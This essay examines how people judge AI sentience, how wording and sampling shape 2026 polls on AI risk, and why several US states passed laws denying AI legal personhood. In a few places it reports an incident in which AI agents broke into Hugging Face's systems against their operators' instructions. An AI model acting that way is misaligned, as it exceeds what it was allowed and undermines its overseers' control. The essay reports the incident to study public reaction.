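Reactions to imagined AIs are a weak guide to reactions to real ones. Caviola points out that people predict their own emotional reactions badly and may picture Emma as slightly robotic however the text describes her. Many of his participants gave her lack of biology as a reason for denying that she had feelings. In another experiment, people attributed only about half as much sentience to a "digital human" as to a biological one, although they were told that both had exactly the same capacity for suffering and pleasure. But people are more open to the idea of AI having feelings when asked about future AI in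 general than when asked about a specific character. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports that in polls, people do not rule out subjective experience in future AI.

### When a chatbot claims to suffer

Caviola and a colleague, Allen, also ran an experiment with a real chatbot instead of an imagined machine. Participants played three rounds of a game with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to act as if it were sentient. In each round, participants could "harm" the chatbot for extra money or leave it alone. If they harmed it, it described its pain at length and begged them to stop; otherwise, it thanked them.

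On a scale from 0 (none) to 100 (as much as a human), people rated the AI's capacity to suffer at 9.5 on average before the game and 15.1 afterwards. Most seem to have thought the pleading was a performance. The change is small for such a vivid display, and part of it might come from answering the same question twice. But the game was brief, so the result does not show what people would believe about a companion chatbot they had grown attached to over months.

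Behaviour in the game is harder to interpret. Caviola describes participants as reluctant to harm the AI, but they harmed it in about 1.8 of the three rounds, or 60% of their opportunities. *Reluctance to Harm AI*, an account of this kind of game with 394 online participants, uses the same idea in its title. In *Moral Concern for AI*, 498 Americans played with the newer GPT-4o and harmed it in 1.4 rounds. People who cared only about money would have harmed it in all three, so many of them had another reason to hold back. When Caviola and Allen asked people why they had refrained, many answered that harming it was "just wrong" or would reflect badly on a person's character, so belief in its suffering was probably not the main reason.

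The game did not include a chatbot that denied having feelings, as products such as ChatGPT usually do when asked, so it can't show whether such denials lower belief. Any drop would have been small, though, because starting ratings were below 10 out of 100.

### What beliefs about animals suggest

People's views about animal minds depend on more than the evidence. *What will society think about AI consciousness?* (Caviola, Sebo and Birch, 2025) draws on attitudes to animals to identify psychological, social and economic pressures that could shape beliefs about AI. A longer article by Caviola alone describes many of these pressures. The table shows which of them researchers have tested in relation to AI.

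| Pressure on belief | Example from animals or ordinary life | Evidence on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like cues (psychological) | People respond to large eyes and familiar expressions | Tested with imagined machines. A human-like body raised ratings slightly. |
| Attachment (psychological) | People look after pets and ignore animals on factory farms | Partly tested. An imagined emotional connection raised ratings, but the experiments did not follow real relationships. |
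| Expert opinion (social) | Experts have supported movements for animal rights | Tested. The effect was about five points out of 100. |
| Other people's beliefs (social) | A person may hesitate to hold a view that nobody around them shares | Untested in these experiments |
| The cost of believing (economic) | People play down the minds of animals they eat | Tested on animals, but only a prediction for AI |

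Many users would have a reason to doubt that a machine had feelings if acknowledging them meant paying it, giving it rest or no longer using it. Companies that rent out AI workers would have the same reason, and Caviola expects some of them to resist the idea. A company that sells AI companions might instead profit from making them seem happy, much as food companies advertise contented cows. He predicts that people would then worry about the chatbot they talk to every evening and ignore an equally advanced system that processes invoices. All of this is reasonable speculation based on how people treat animals.

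The comparison between animals and AI also has limits. When a dog yelps and pulls its paw away, pain is the best explanation, because nobody trained the dog to imitate a creature in pain. Language models are trained to imitate human writing, so the same inference doesn't hold when one pleads for mercy. Animals are also less likely than AI to take over companies or governments. Caviola suggests that people may resist the idea of AI sentience partly because rights for machines could shift power away from humans. Fear of a machine would then be a reason to deny that it has feelings, whereas in many films the machine's feelings are part of what makes it frightening.

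Belief that machines are conscious may change little by itself. Most people accept that animals can suffer, yet most of them eat meat. In PRISM's *A Future with Digital Minds?*, a podcast interview with Caviola, the host Calum Chace argues that society will settle the question of machine consciousness through what people do, as it did with animal consciousness. On this view, a survey that found widespread belief in conscious machines would not be a good predictor of laws to protect them.

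### Stories that merge sentience with autonomy

People easily infer sentience from autonomy, and vice versa. In the first Corion experiment, describing Corion as autonomous raised ratings of its sentience by about 30 points out of 100. In the second, participants tended to assume that a sentient assistant was also autonomous. A journalist who mentions only one of these qualities may therefore lead readers to assume both.

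Readers of the 2022 LaMDA headline learned that an engineer thought a chatbot had come to life, but not what the chatbot could do by itself. The second experiment tested a similar situation, in which people assumed the AI was autonomous without being told so and became more worried about AI. LaMDA could only reply to messages. If autonomy is the source of the fear, stating that limit would probably reassure readers more than arguing about whether a chatbot can feel.

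Reports of the Hugging Face break-in emphasised autonomy instead. They described agents acting against their operators' instructions and did not need to mention feelings. Removing words like "wanted" or "angry" from such a report would make it more accurate, but probably not much less alarming, because it would still describe autonomous behaviour.

It is unclear whether people are most frightened by a machine that is both sentient and autonomous. Pauketat and colleagues cite earlier research in which people found an AI that could both think and feel scarier than one that could do only one of these. In their own third experiment, the Corion with both qualities led people to see more harm in AI than the version with neither quality or the version that was only sentient. The fourth experiment, with twice as many people, found no clear differences between the four versions.

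Concern for an AI and fear of it can also lead to opposite demands. Someone who thinks an AI can suffer may want rules about how companies treat it, or even legal personhood for it, while someone who thinks it is dangerous may want its makers to control it more tightly. Caviola warns that people who believe an AI is sentient could come to see safety training as brainwashing and oppose it. The questions about bans in the Corion experiments can't separate these motives. One was about banning the development of sentient AI, which a person might support out of fear or pity.

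## What polls show about belief in AI minds and fear of AI

Two surveys of Americans seem to contradict each other. In *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (2024), Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming reported that two-thirds of 300 people attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT. In a later survey of 1,202 people, 45% called conscious AI impossible and only 23% called it possible. Anyone who thinks ChatGPT is slightly conscious ought to think conscious AI is possible, so the share who called it possible should have been the larger one.

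The gap probably comes more from how the researchers asked and counted than from a change in what people believe. Polls about the dangers of AI have the same problem, although they consistently show that most Americans see a serious risk and want development to slow down. They contain little evidence that news coverage caused the worry.

### How the question changes the answer

Colombatto and Fleming used a scale from 1 to 100, where 1 meant that ChatGPT clearly had no experiences, and counted everyone who answered above 1. Someone who gave ChatGPT a 5 was therefore among the two-thirds. People who are almost sure that a chatbot feels nothing may still avoid the lowest score. If asked to choose between "possible" and "impossible", they may pick "impossible" or take neither side, as 32% did in the later survey.

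In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Noemi Dreksler and eight colleagues asked people to estimate the probability that AI systems already had subjective experience. They recruited 838 American adults in May 2024 and analysed the answers of 825. The median answer was 5%, so at least half of the sample put the chance at 5% or more. A researcher who counted every answer above zero could therefore report that most Americans think AI may be conscious, while one who used the median could report that the typical American is 95% sure it isn't.

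The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the Sentience Institute has run since 2021, lets people answer that they are not sure. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, report that in late 2024, 38% of a representative sample said they were not sure whether sentient AI already exists.

| Survey | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
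| 300 Americans | How far can ChatGPT have experiences, from 1 to 100? | Two-thirds chose more than 1 |
| 1,202 Americans | Is conscious AI possible? | 23% possible, 45% impossible |
| 825 Americans, May 2024 | How likely is it that AI has subjective experience now? | Median answer 5% |
| AIMS, 1,099 Americans, late 2024 | Do sentient robots or AIs exist? | 17% yes, 45% no, 38% not sure |
| AIMS, 1,099 Americans, late 2024 | Are sentient robots or AIs possible? | 35% yes, 25% no, 40% not sure |

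The AIMS answers on possibility are nearly the reverse of those from the survey of 1,202 people. But the two surveys used different terms ("sentient" AI in one and "conscious" AI in the other), offered different answer choices, and reached different people. The results don't show which of these differences mattered.

Pollsters can test whether the form of a question affects the answers by giving different versions to people in the same survey. Dreksler's team did this with predictions of when AI would have subjective experience. Some people gave the probability that it would happen by certain dates, and their median answers were 30% by 2034 and 60% by 2100. Others named the year by which the probability would reach 50%, and their median answer was 2050. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers and found no significant difference between the two versions.

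That result is reassuring, but the version that asked for a year did not let people answer "never". When the team asked directly about that possibility, the public's median answer was a 25% chance that AI would never have subjective experience. The AIMS survey asked people to guess how many years it would take for AI to become sentient, and *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* reports that the median guess in 2023 was only five years. A headline saying that Americans expect sentient AI by 2028 would match the AIMS result but badly misrepresent the other survey.

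### Who answers the question

Many studies of belief in AI minds recruit through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Its "representative sample" option matches the population on characteristics such as age, sex, ethnicity and political affiliation. To test whether this matching is good enough, Pauketat and colleagues gave the AIMS questionnaire to 1,510 people from Prolific and 1,099 from a sample that the polling company Ipsos and other panels had matched more fully to the census.

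| | Ipsos sample | Prolific sample |
|---|---|---|
| Say sentient AI already exists | 17% | 11% |
| Say sentient AI is possible | 35% | 41% |
| Support a ban on developing sentient AI | 66% | 57% |
| Have had a conversation with a robot or AI | 29% | 64% |

The two samples differed significantly on 82% of the questions. Many of these differences were probably small, given the size of the samples, but the nine-point gap on the ban is large enough to matter to a campaigner or legislator.

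People on Prolific were more liberal, less religious and much more familiar with AI, but adjusting for such differences did not reliably close the gaps in views about AI. Factors missing from the researchers' model accounted for about 96% of the difference in moral concern for AI. The errors also vary in direction, since people on Prolific were less likely to think sentient AI exists but more likely to think it possible.

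Dreksler's team also recruited the public through Prolific, so their median of 5% may be too low for the whole country. An unrepresentative sample is less of a problem for experiments than for polls, because experiments compare two groups from the same pool. Caviola's finding that people rated a human-like AI below an ant could still be true of the country even if both ratings were somewhat inaccurate.

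Reader polls are a much worse guide to public opinion. When the science news website Live Science polls its readers on the dangers of AI, the people who answer have found the website, opened an article about AI and cared enough to vote. Nobody knows how they differ from everyone else, so no adjustment can correct for the difference. More votes would only measure that group's views more precisely.

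### What people want done about conscious AI

Dreksler's team put the same questions to 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Only 6.2% of those invited took part. The invitation said the survey was about AI but did not mention consciousness, which makes it less likely that people with strong views on machine minds were overrepresented.

The researchers' median estimate that AI already had subjective experience was 1%, compared with the public's 5%. They differed more over policy:

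| Statement about AI with subjective experience | Public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Developers should start putting safeguards in place now | 85% agree | 68% agree |
| Developers should never choose to build it | 41% agree, 31% disagree | 17% agree, 59% disagree |
| Governments should regulate it immediately | 66% agree | 41% agree, 40% disagree |
| It would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without experience | 59% agree, 14% disagree | 46% agree, 25% disagree |

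The 85% support for safeguards is not clearly a strong mandate, because the statement did not say what the safeguards were for or whom they should protect. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* acknowledges that its results cannot separate concern for people from concern for the AI. Only the AI researchers answered the survey's experimental questions, so the survey provides no evidence about what would raise or lower public support for safeguards.

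The answers about danger seem to conflict with the Corion experiments, in which sentience did not reliably make AI seem more harmful. The difference may arise because people who are asked a general question are free to imagine a powerful, independent machine.

Measured support for a government ban can depend heavily on the questionnaire. In Dreksler's survey, 31% of the public supported banning AI with subjective experience and 41% opposed it. About six months later, 57% of the Prolific sample in AIMS supported a ban on developing sentient AI. Both samples came from Prolific, so the recruitment website can't explain the gap. The AIMS percentages exclude people with no opinion, but excluding everyone who took neither side in Dreksler's survey raises support only to 43%. The wording and the surrounding questions probably account for much of the remaining gap.

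The AIMS survey project has produced two figures for support for banning sentient AI in 2023. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* reports 69%, while Pauketat and colleagues report 62%. The figures may differ because AIMS ran two surveys that year with different sets of questions.

### Fear of AI in September 2026

In several polls in September 2026, pollsters asked Americans whether AI could destroy humanity or escape control. Public First, a London research firm, conducted the most widely reported one for the news organisation Politico. The firm surveyed 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September, while former and current Anthropic employees were publicly warning that AI might kill everyone.

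Interfax's *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество*, a Russian news agency's report on the poll, gives the full set of answers. 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk, 26% a moderate risk, 15% a very low risk and 7% no risk. The other 15% didn't know. The headline figure of 63% adds the first three groups together, but the same answers support several other figures:

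| Who counts | Share |
|---|---|
| People who think destruction is almost certain | 17% |
| People who see at least a significant risk | 37% |
| People who see at least a moderate risk | 63% |
| People who see at least a moderate risk, leaving out "don't know" | 74% |
| People who see any risk, including a very low one | 78% |

Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's summary that 63% "say AI could destroy humanity one day". That summary is slightly inaccurate, because people who see a very low risk also think it could happen. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, strays much further from the data. The poll asked about risk, and people can think a disaster moderately likely without feeling terrified, as many who live near a fault line do.

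Republicans and Democrats gave similar answers about the danger of AI but differed on whether to pause its development. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that the pollsters grouped people by their 2024 presidential vote. Its figures add up to 61% of the right and 72% of the left seeing at least a moderate risk. (Interfax gives 70% for Democrats.) On the right, 44% wanted to pause development and 40% wanted to continue, compared with 58% and 28% on the left.

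International competition may explain part of this. Nearly half of Trump voters thought the United States should not fall behind other countries in AI even if that meant taking risks, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the poll. Public First asked the same questions in Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada and France. Across the six countries, 55% to 65% of respondents saw at least a moderate risk and 45% to 51% wanted a pause, so the American figures were not unusual.

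Two other polls that month found more concern about people using AI to do harm than about AI acting on its own, even though the latter was in the news. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, reports that most adults worried about AI acting on its own to harm people, and even more worried about people using AI to do harm. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people to choose between the two concerns, and 52% were more concerned about humans using AI against humanity, compared with 33% who were more concerned about autonomous agents.

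AI also isn't a political priority for most voters. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters listed AI among their two most important issues. "Don't care" is an exaggeration, since voters can care about issues outside their top two. But such a poll gives politicians little reason to expect votes to depend on AI.

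### Support for slowing, pausing and stopping

Polls on the pace of AI development produce very different numbers because they offer people different choices.

| Poll | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Politico, 13 to 15 September 2026 | Pause, because AI is advanced enough, or continue for its benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Reuters/Ipsos, ended 20 September 2026 | Slowing down would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad |
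| AP-NORC, 24 to 28 September 2026 | AI is developing too fast, about right or too slowly | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slowly |
| Quinnipiac, published 30 September 2026 | Four options for what companies should do | 30% stop until someone can evaluate safety, 47% slow down |

The AP-NORC poll has the strongest sample. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that it reached 2,140 adults by internet and telephone through a probability-based panel, meaning the pollsters invited people at random instead of accepting volunteers. In the poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing "too fast". But the question covered only the speed of development, not whether anyone should do anything about it. The earlier Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), published in March, found that a slight majority thought AI was developing faster than they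 had expected. This is even weaker evidence of concern, because a person can be surprised by fast progress and pleased about it.

Politico's 48% for a pause and Quinnipiac's 30% for stopping are compatible. People who want companies to be more careful have to choose between a pause and full speed in Politico's question, but can choose to slow down in Quinnipiac's. CBS News likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Politico's question also combines two ideas, so someone who thinks AI is not yet advanced enough but wants a pause for safety has no answer that fits.

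Organisations that campaign on AI tend to get higher figures. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reported that just under two-thirds of Americans supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. The condition makes the proposal attractive because few people want to oppose proof of safety, and the summary mentions no benefits that a pause would delay. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reported that 86% of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. An off switch sounds as if it has no drawbacks, so the figure shows little about what people would give up to have one.

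Some proposals get high support even when the question mentions a drawback. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% favoured requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Support for safety standards therefore seems broad and fairly firm, while support for a halt depends heavily on the alternatives.

### Why two extinction polls do not make a trend

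In 2023, 48% of people in an AIMS survey agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction. In 2026, Politico found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The questions differ in almost every respect, so the 15-point gap is not good evidence that fear rose over those three years.

- AIMS asked people to agree or disagree with a statement. People tend to agree with statements in surveys, whatever the subject, so this format usually gives higher figures than a choice between levels of risk.
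- "Likely" is a stronger word than "moderate risk". A person who puts the chance of extinction at 10% might call it a moderate risk but would not call it likely.
- AIMS normally leaves out people with no opinion when it calculates agreement. Politico's 63% is a share of everyone, including the 15% who didn't know.
- The two polls used different companies and samples, and the AIMS comparison with Prolific found that the choice of sample alone can move a result by nine points.

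The supposed trend can go up or down depending on which polls and answers are compared. If "almost certain" and "significant risk" are the closest match to "likely", the share fell from 48% to 37%. The poll that Jain describes used the word "likely", as AIMS did, and found only 27%, which would be an even steeper fall. That comparison is also unreliable, because the poll covered registered voters and not all adults.

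A question's time span matters too. Rethink Priorities (2023) polled 2,444 American adults in April 2023 and asked separately about extinction within 10 years and within 50. Someone may see almost no risk in the next decade but considerable risk over a lifetime, so a question with a deadline can't be compared with one about whether extinction will happen "one day".

### Did coverage change opinion?

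A poll taken after a frightening story can't show how the story affected people's views. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, mentioned *Terminator* when a reporter asked him about AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). But his main concern was that self-driving trucks would take his job. He used the film to talk about AI, but it may not have contributed to his worry.

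Pollsters can measure a change only by asking the same question in the same way before and after an event, and a few have done so.

| Repeated question | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg) | 65%, February to March 2026 | 68%, June to July 2026 |
| AI's impact on the country will be negative (Annenberg) | 42%, February to March 2026 | 39%, June to July 2026 |
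| Oppose new data centres nearby (Annenberg) | 49%, February to March 2026 | 61%, June to July 2026 |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 55%, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 |
| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36%, August 2026 | 39%, September 2026 |

The best of these is the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), because 1,241 people answered in both waves. Researchers can therefore measure how individuals' answers changed, without differences in who responded to each wave affecting the result. Neither views on regulation nor expectations about AI's impact changed significantly. Opposition to local data centres rose by about 12 points, so the survey could detect a large change, but it could have missed a small one. Among people who answered twice, the 95% confidence interval for the change in the share wanting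 more regulation runs from −0.3 to +7.1 points.

But the second wave ended on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in to its systems and before OpenAI had traced the attack to its own agents. Nearly all respondents had answered before they could have read a story about rogue AI. The survey is good evidence that opinion on regulation was fairly steady in the first half of 2026, but it provides almost no evidence about the effect of the incident.

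Quinnipiac ran two polls in 2026, one before and one after the summer's news, and the share expecting more harm than good from AI barely changed. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports a larger, earlier rise of 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026. This is some evidence against the idea that the break-in turned the public against AI. However, the question was about people's day-to-day lives, and someone could become much more afraid of a catastrophe without expecting AI to make their daily life worse.

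The Reuters/Ipsos question is closer to a measure of general alarm. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* describes the 39% in September as the highest figure since the series began in March. Of the 1,277 people in that poll, 69% said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. But a three-point rise between two samples of about this size could be due to chance. Both polls also took place after the Hugging Face story, so the difference between them could at most reflect later news.

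In longer series, by contrast, too much happens between waves. Gallup's yearly survey with Bentley University found that attitudes to AI cooled in 2026 after improving for two years, particularly among young adults.

The AIMS survey questioned 1,232 people in late 2021, about seven months before Blake Lemoine's claims that LaMDA was sentient became news, and put the same questions to 1,169 different people in April and May 2023. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* reports that people in the second survey saw more of a mind in AI, felt more moral concern for it and felt more threatened by it. Support for legal rights for sentient AI hardly changed, from 37% to 38%. The LaMDA story could have influenced these beliefs, but ChatGPT also came out between the surveys, and millions of people had begun talking to an AI themselves.

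Another approach is to ask people how much they read and watch about AI, as AIMS does. The statistics that Pauketat and colleagues report imply that people who read and watched more saw more of a mind in AI but felt less threatened by it. The Annenberg results fit this pattern. In the summer wave, 91% of heavy users of AI had heard at least a moderate amount about it, and 29% expected its impact on the country to be negative. Among non-users, 53% had heard that much and 54% expected a negative impact.

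These results suggest that stories about AI do not mainly spread fear, since the people who see the most of them are not the most afraid. But enthusiasts may read more about AI, and the AIMS question combines news, films, product descriptions and research papers, so it does not distinguish people who watch films about AI from people who read software manuals.

The Annenberg panel could support a much better test, because almost all of its members gave their views before the break-in became known. A third interview could repeat the old questions and then ask whether people had heard about the break-in. If worry had grown more among those who had heard than among those who hadn't, and had been changing at the same rate in both groups before July, the story would be a likely cause. The order of the questions would matter, because asking about the break-in first would reveal it to people who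 hadn't heard and could affect their other answers.

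## What lawmakers did, and whether the narratives caused it

By December 2026 at least four American states had laws excluding AI from legal personhood, the status of holding rights and duties. New York had also passed a law to stop chatbots from leading children to believe the chatbots are alive. Stories about self-aware machines explain only a little of this. The first personhood laws came out of disputes over rights for rivers and animals, and sponsors of the later ones talked mostly about liability, religion and people who grow attached to chatbots. After the alarm about rogue AI in the summer of 2026, federal officials opened investigations and the White House signed a voluntary agreement with AI companies, but Congress had done little by the end of October.

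### How to tell whether a story caused a law

Four kinds of evidence help to check whether a film about machine minds caused a later bill on the subject, because the timing alone may make it seem so.

1. Stated reasons. Sponsors explain their bills in hearings and press releases. A story they mention may have moved them, but they may also have picked it later because it would persuade colleagues.
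2. Timing. A story cannot have inspired a bill that someone filed before the story appeared, although it could still have helped the bill to pass.
3. Copied text. If a legislator copied another state's law, the reasons for the original wording matter more than the local news.
4. Rival explanations. If a bill would probably have existed anyway, for instance because a lobby group wanted it, it is weak evidence for the power of stories.

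Only timing can rule a story out completely. The other three make it a more or less likely cause.

### Where each personhood law stands

| State | Measure | What it does about AI | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | HB 720 | Bars the state from granting it personhood | Law since 1 July 2022 |
| North Dakota | HB 1361 | Leaves it out of the legal definition of "person" | Law since 12 April 2023 |
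| Utah | HB 249 | Bars government bodies from granting or recognising its personhood | Became law in 2024 |
| Tennessee | SB 837 | Leaves it out of the legal definition of "person" | Law since 23 April 2026 |
| Oklahoma | HB 3546 | Would deny it personhood | Passed the House, stalled in the Senate |
| Ohio | HB 469 | Would declare it nonsentient and deny it personhood | In a House committee |
| Missouri, South Carolina, Washington | Several bills | Would deny it personhood; a Missouri bill would also declare it non-sentient | Pending in spring 2026, with no sign of enactment since |
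| Kentucky | Proposal | Would confirm that it is not a person or a shield from criminal liability | Announced in September 2026 |

Troutman Pepper Locke's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) reported on 20 April that the Tennessee legislature had passed its bill, and the bill tracker FastDemocracy shows that it became Public Chapter 781 later that month. *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, an essay by Tony Rost in The Regulatory Review, lists the bill as pending, which is out of date.

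The law's scope is less certain. Orrick's *Tennessee*, a law firm's list of the state's AI laws, describes the law as excluding AI from the definitions of "person", "human being", "life" and "natural person". FastDemocracy's summary of the enacted text mentions only "person". The sponsors' original bill also covered "life" and "natural persons", so Orrick may be describing an earlier draft.

The best clue to whether the bills in Missouri, South Carolina and Washington became law is a count in *The Rights Monster*, a working paper against AI personhood. Hoel and Aguirre (2026) wrote there in November that at least four states prohibited it. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee make four, which suggests that the bills in the other three states had not become law, although "at least" leaves room for a fifth.

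### A list written for rivers and animals

Idaho's law covers "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects", according to the text in Justia's *Personhood Status* (2023). It does not change the legal status of existing companies and towns. The sponsor, Republican Representative Tammy Nichols, was less concerned with AI than with environmental campaigns. East Idaho News' *Bill would bar Idaho's lands and animals from 'personhood'* reported that she wanted to stop campaigners from giving animals and objects some of a person's legal rights as a way to protect the environment.

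The Idaho Freedom Foundation, which analyses bills in the state, justified the whole list by arguing that property rights include the right to own and control animals, natural resources and technology. On that view, AI belongs on the list because people own it, which explains its inclusion without any story about machine minds.

The two most obvious explanations for the law cannot be right, because the governor signed it on 31 March 2022, more than two months before a Google engineer's claims about LaMDA became news and eight months before the release of ChatGPT.

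Older stories did come up in the debate. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, a study of the Idaho and Utah laws, reports that Nichols warned a committee about orangutans with legal rights, a tree that owned itself and brothels staffed by robots. Liebman argues that the laws' supporters used dubious examples like these to create a moral panic. He runs an animal-rights programme at a law school and opposes the laws, so his reading of their motives is not neutral, but he takes the examples from recordings of the hearings.

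The robot brothel probably didn't decide the result. The Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 720* (2022) passed the House 50 to 17 and the Senate 30 to 5. Defeating it in the House would have required 17 supporters to switch their votes.

A published article did prompt the North Dakota bill, but the article was about nature. In written testimony in the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *2023 House Standing Committee Minutes* (2023), Representative Cole Christensen said he had been reading a World Economic Forum article called "What if nature became a legal person?" He then looked into rivers with legal rights and found another article on whether an AI could count as an inventor under patent law, a question that doesn't involve machines that feel or rebel.

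His bill also closely resembled Idaho's. Both listed the same four kinds of thing in the same order, and both protected the status of legal persons "in or of any municipality, organization, corporation, or other legal or business entity". Christensen didn't mention Idaho in his testimony. Most likely, he got the idea from the article and he, or whoever drafted the bill, took most of the wording from Idaho's law.

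Members of the public raised the idea of a self-aware machine more directly. One of the five residents who wrote to the House committee, Lisa Pulkrabek, warned that computers might realise they were smarter than humans and want human rights, and cited Elon Musk's view that AI could be very dangerous. Another, an engineer, feared that nobody could sue an AI with no bank account. Two others sent the same two sentences about human dignity and God-given rights, which suggests an organised campaign, so letters like these are a poor measure of how many people came to the worry independently.

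The House committee held a ten-minute hearing on the bill and recommended it by 12 votes to 1 in a three-minute meeting the next day, so its members can't have debated machine consciousness at any length. The original bill would also have denied personhood to corporations and government bodies. Senators replaced it with a short change to the definition of "person", which took effect on 12 April 2023, according to the North Dakota Legislative Council's *2023 North Dakota Century Code Title Summaries* (2023). As Liebman points out, the final version defines "person" for interpreting the state's laws and doesn't forbid anyone to grant AI personhood.

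Utah's law adds land, atmospheric gases, weather and plants to the list, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, a law-review article. The sponsor, Representative Walt Brooks, said the law identifies personhood with "a human being, and that's it", although Utah still treats corporations as legal persons.

Rost found that bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri all reuse Utah's definitions and its list of 11 categories. The Washington bill includes AI because that was in the text it copied, but the bill has an obvious local cause. In November 2024, voters in Everett gave legal rights to the Snohomish River, and three months later Representative Hunter Abell introduced his bill against what he called "a radical, anti-development agenda".

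Because of this copying, the number of states is a misleading measure of concern about AI. Most of the wording used by Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and the three states that copied them comes from two laws about which nonhuman entities might become legal persons. A legislator who had never heard a story about conscious AI would still have had a reason to support such a law. Liebman expects more of these laws as the movements for animals and nature grow and as AI improves.

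### Religion, marriage and liability

Other bills deal with AI alone. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* is the most sweeping, because it addresses what AI is as well as its legal status. It would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes under the laws of this state" and forbid treating any such system as having "consciousness, self-awareness, or similar traits of living beings".

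"Self-awareness" is a poor choice of word for the Ohio bill because researchers also use it for abilities they can measure. Read literally, the bill would require state officials to deny a measurable ability because its name suggests consciousness. A court would probably read the phrase more narrowly, since it refers to traits of living beings, but the drafters could have avoided the problem by omitting "self-awareness".

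Most of the bill's provisions do not depend on whether an AI system feels anything, so they would work equally well without that sentence. The bill would void any marriage to an AI system, bar AI from owning property or serving as a company director, and make the owner or user responsible for harm the system causes. Owners and developers would have to report incidents involving serious injury, death or major property damage, and could not escape liability by labelling a system "aligned".

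When asked how he could be sure that AI would never have inner experience, the Ohio sponsor answered "imago dei", the belief that humans are made in God's image. Senator Mark Pody of Tennessee likewise wanted a line between machines and "God-created life", according to Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). People who believe that moral standing comes from God have a reason to oppose rights for machines whether or not they have seen a film about the subject. The news may have made the question seem urgent to them, but they answered it from existing beliefs, much as people in Kahan's nanotechnology experiment judged an unfamiliar technology by values they already held.

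Oklahoma has the clearest link to stories about AI minds. Representative Cody Maynard told a reporter that people were trying to marry AI companions and asking whether the systems were sentient, according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. He also wanted to ensure that companies "can't shift off any accidents onto the AI". Either the cultural worry or the legal one could have been enough to motivate him.

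The House passed his bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. PolicyRisk's *Oklahoma HB 3546* (2026) lists it as waiting for a vote of the full Senate on 21 April, and it got no further. Maynard told High Plains Public Radio that many bills "got caught up in the Senate this year" (*Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*, 2026). His two other AI bills, on government use of AI and on chatbots for children, also stalled there. The delay is therefore not good evidence that senators objected to this one.

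Most of the events that sponsors of the Tennessee bill cite can't explain why it was written, because the bill came first. It was filed on 4 February 2025 and then sat in a subcommittee for a year. In a January 2026 press release, the sponsors presented it as a response to a year of rapid change, mentioning AI chief executives, chatbots on election ballots and suicides of people attached to chatbots. These events may explain why the bill began to move again in February 2026.

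The deaths are also an odd reason for this law. A teenager can become dangerously attached to a chatbot whether or not it counts as a person, and the law only sets a definition, without putting any duty on the company that made the chatbot. Another Tennessee measure, Senate Bill 1493, dealt with AI companions directly. PPC Land's *Tennessee senator introduces bill that could make AI companion training a felony* reports that the bill, as first proposed, included criminal penalties for knowingly training AI for prohibited purposes. Although legislators had a frightening and partly true story in front of them, the version that became law in May only requires a report on AI by the end of January 2027, according to FastDemocracy.

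Kentucky's proposal comes from a Democrat, Adrielle Camuel, while most of the other sponsors are Republicans. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that she wants to confirm that AI cannot serve as a shield from criminal liability. She announced the proposal in September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack may have prompted it. The timing alone doesn't show that it did, and Maynard had made a similar argument about liability months earlier.

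### Should a ban on AI personhood expire?

Rost, who runs an organisation called The Harder Problem, accepts that current AI is not a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory. But he objects that the laws contain nothing that would make legislators reconsider them if they are wrong about AI or become wrong later.

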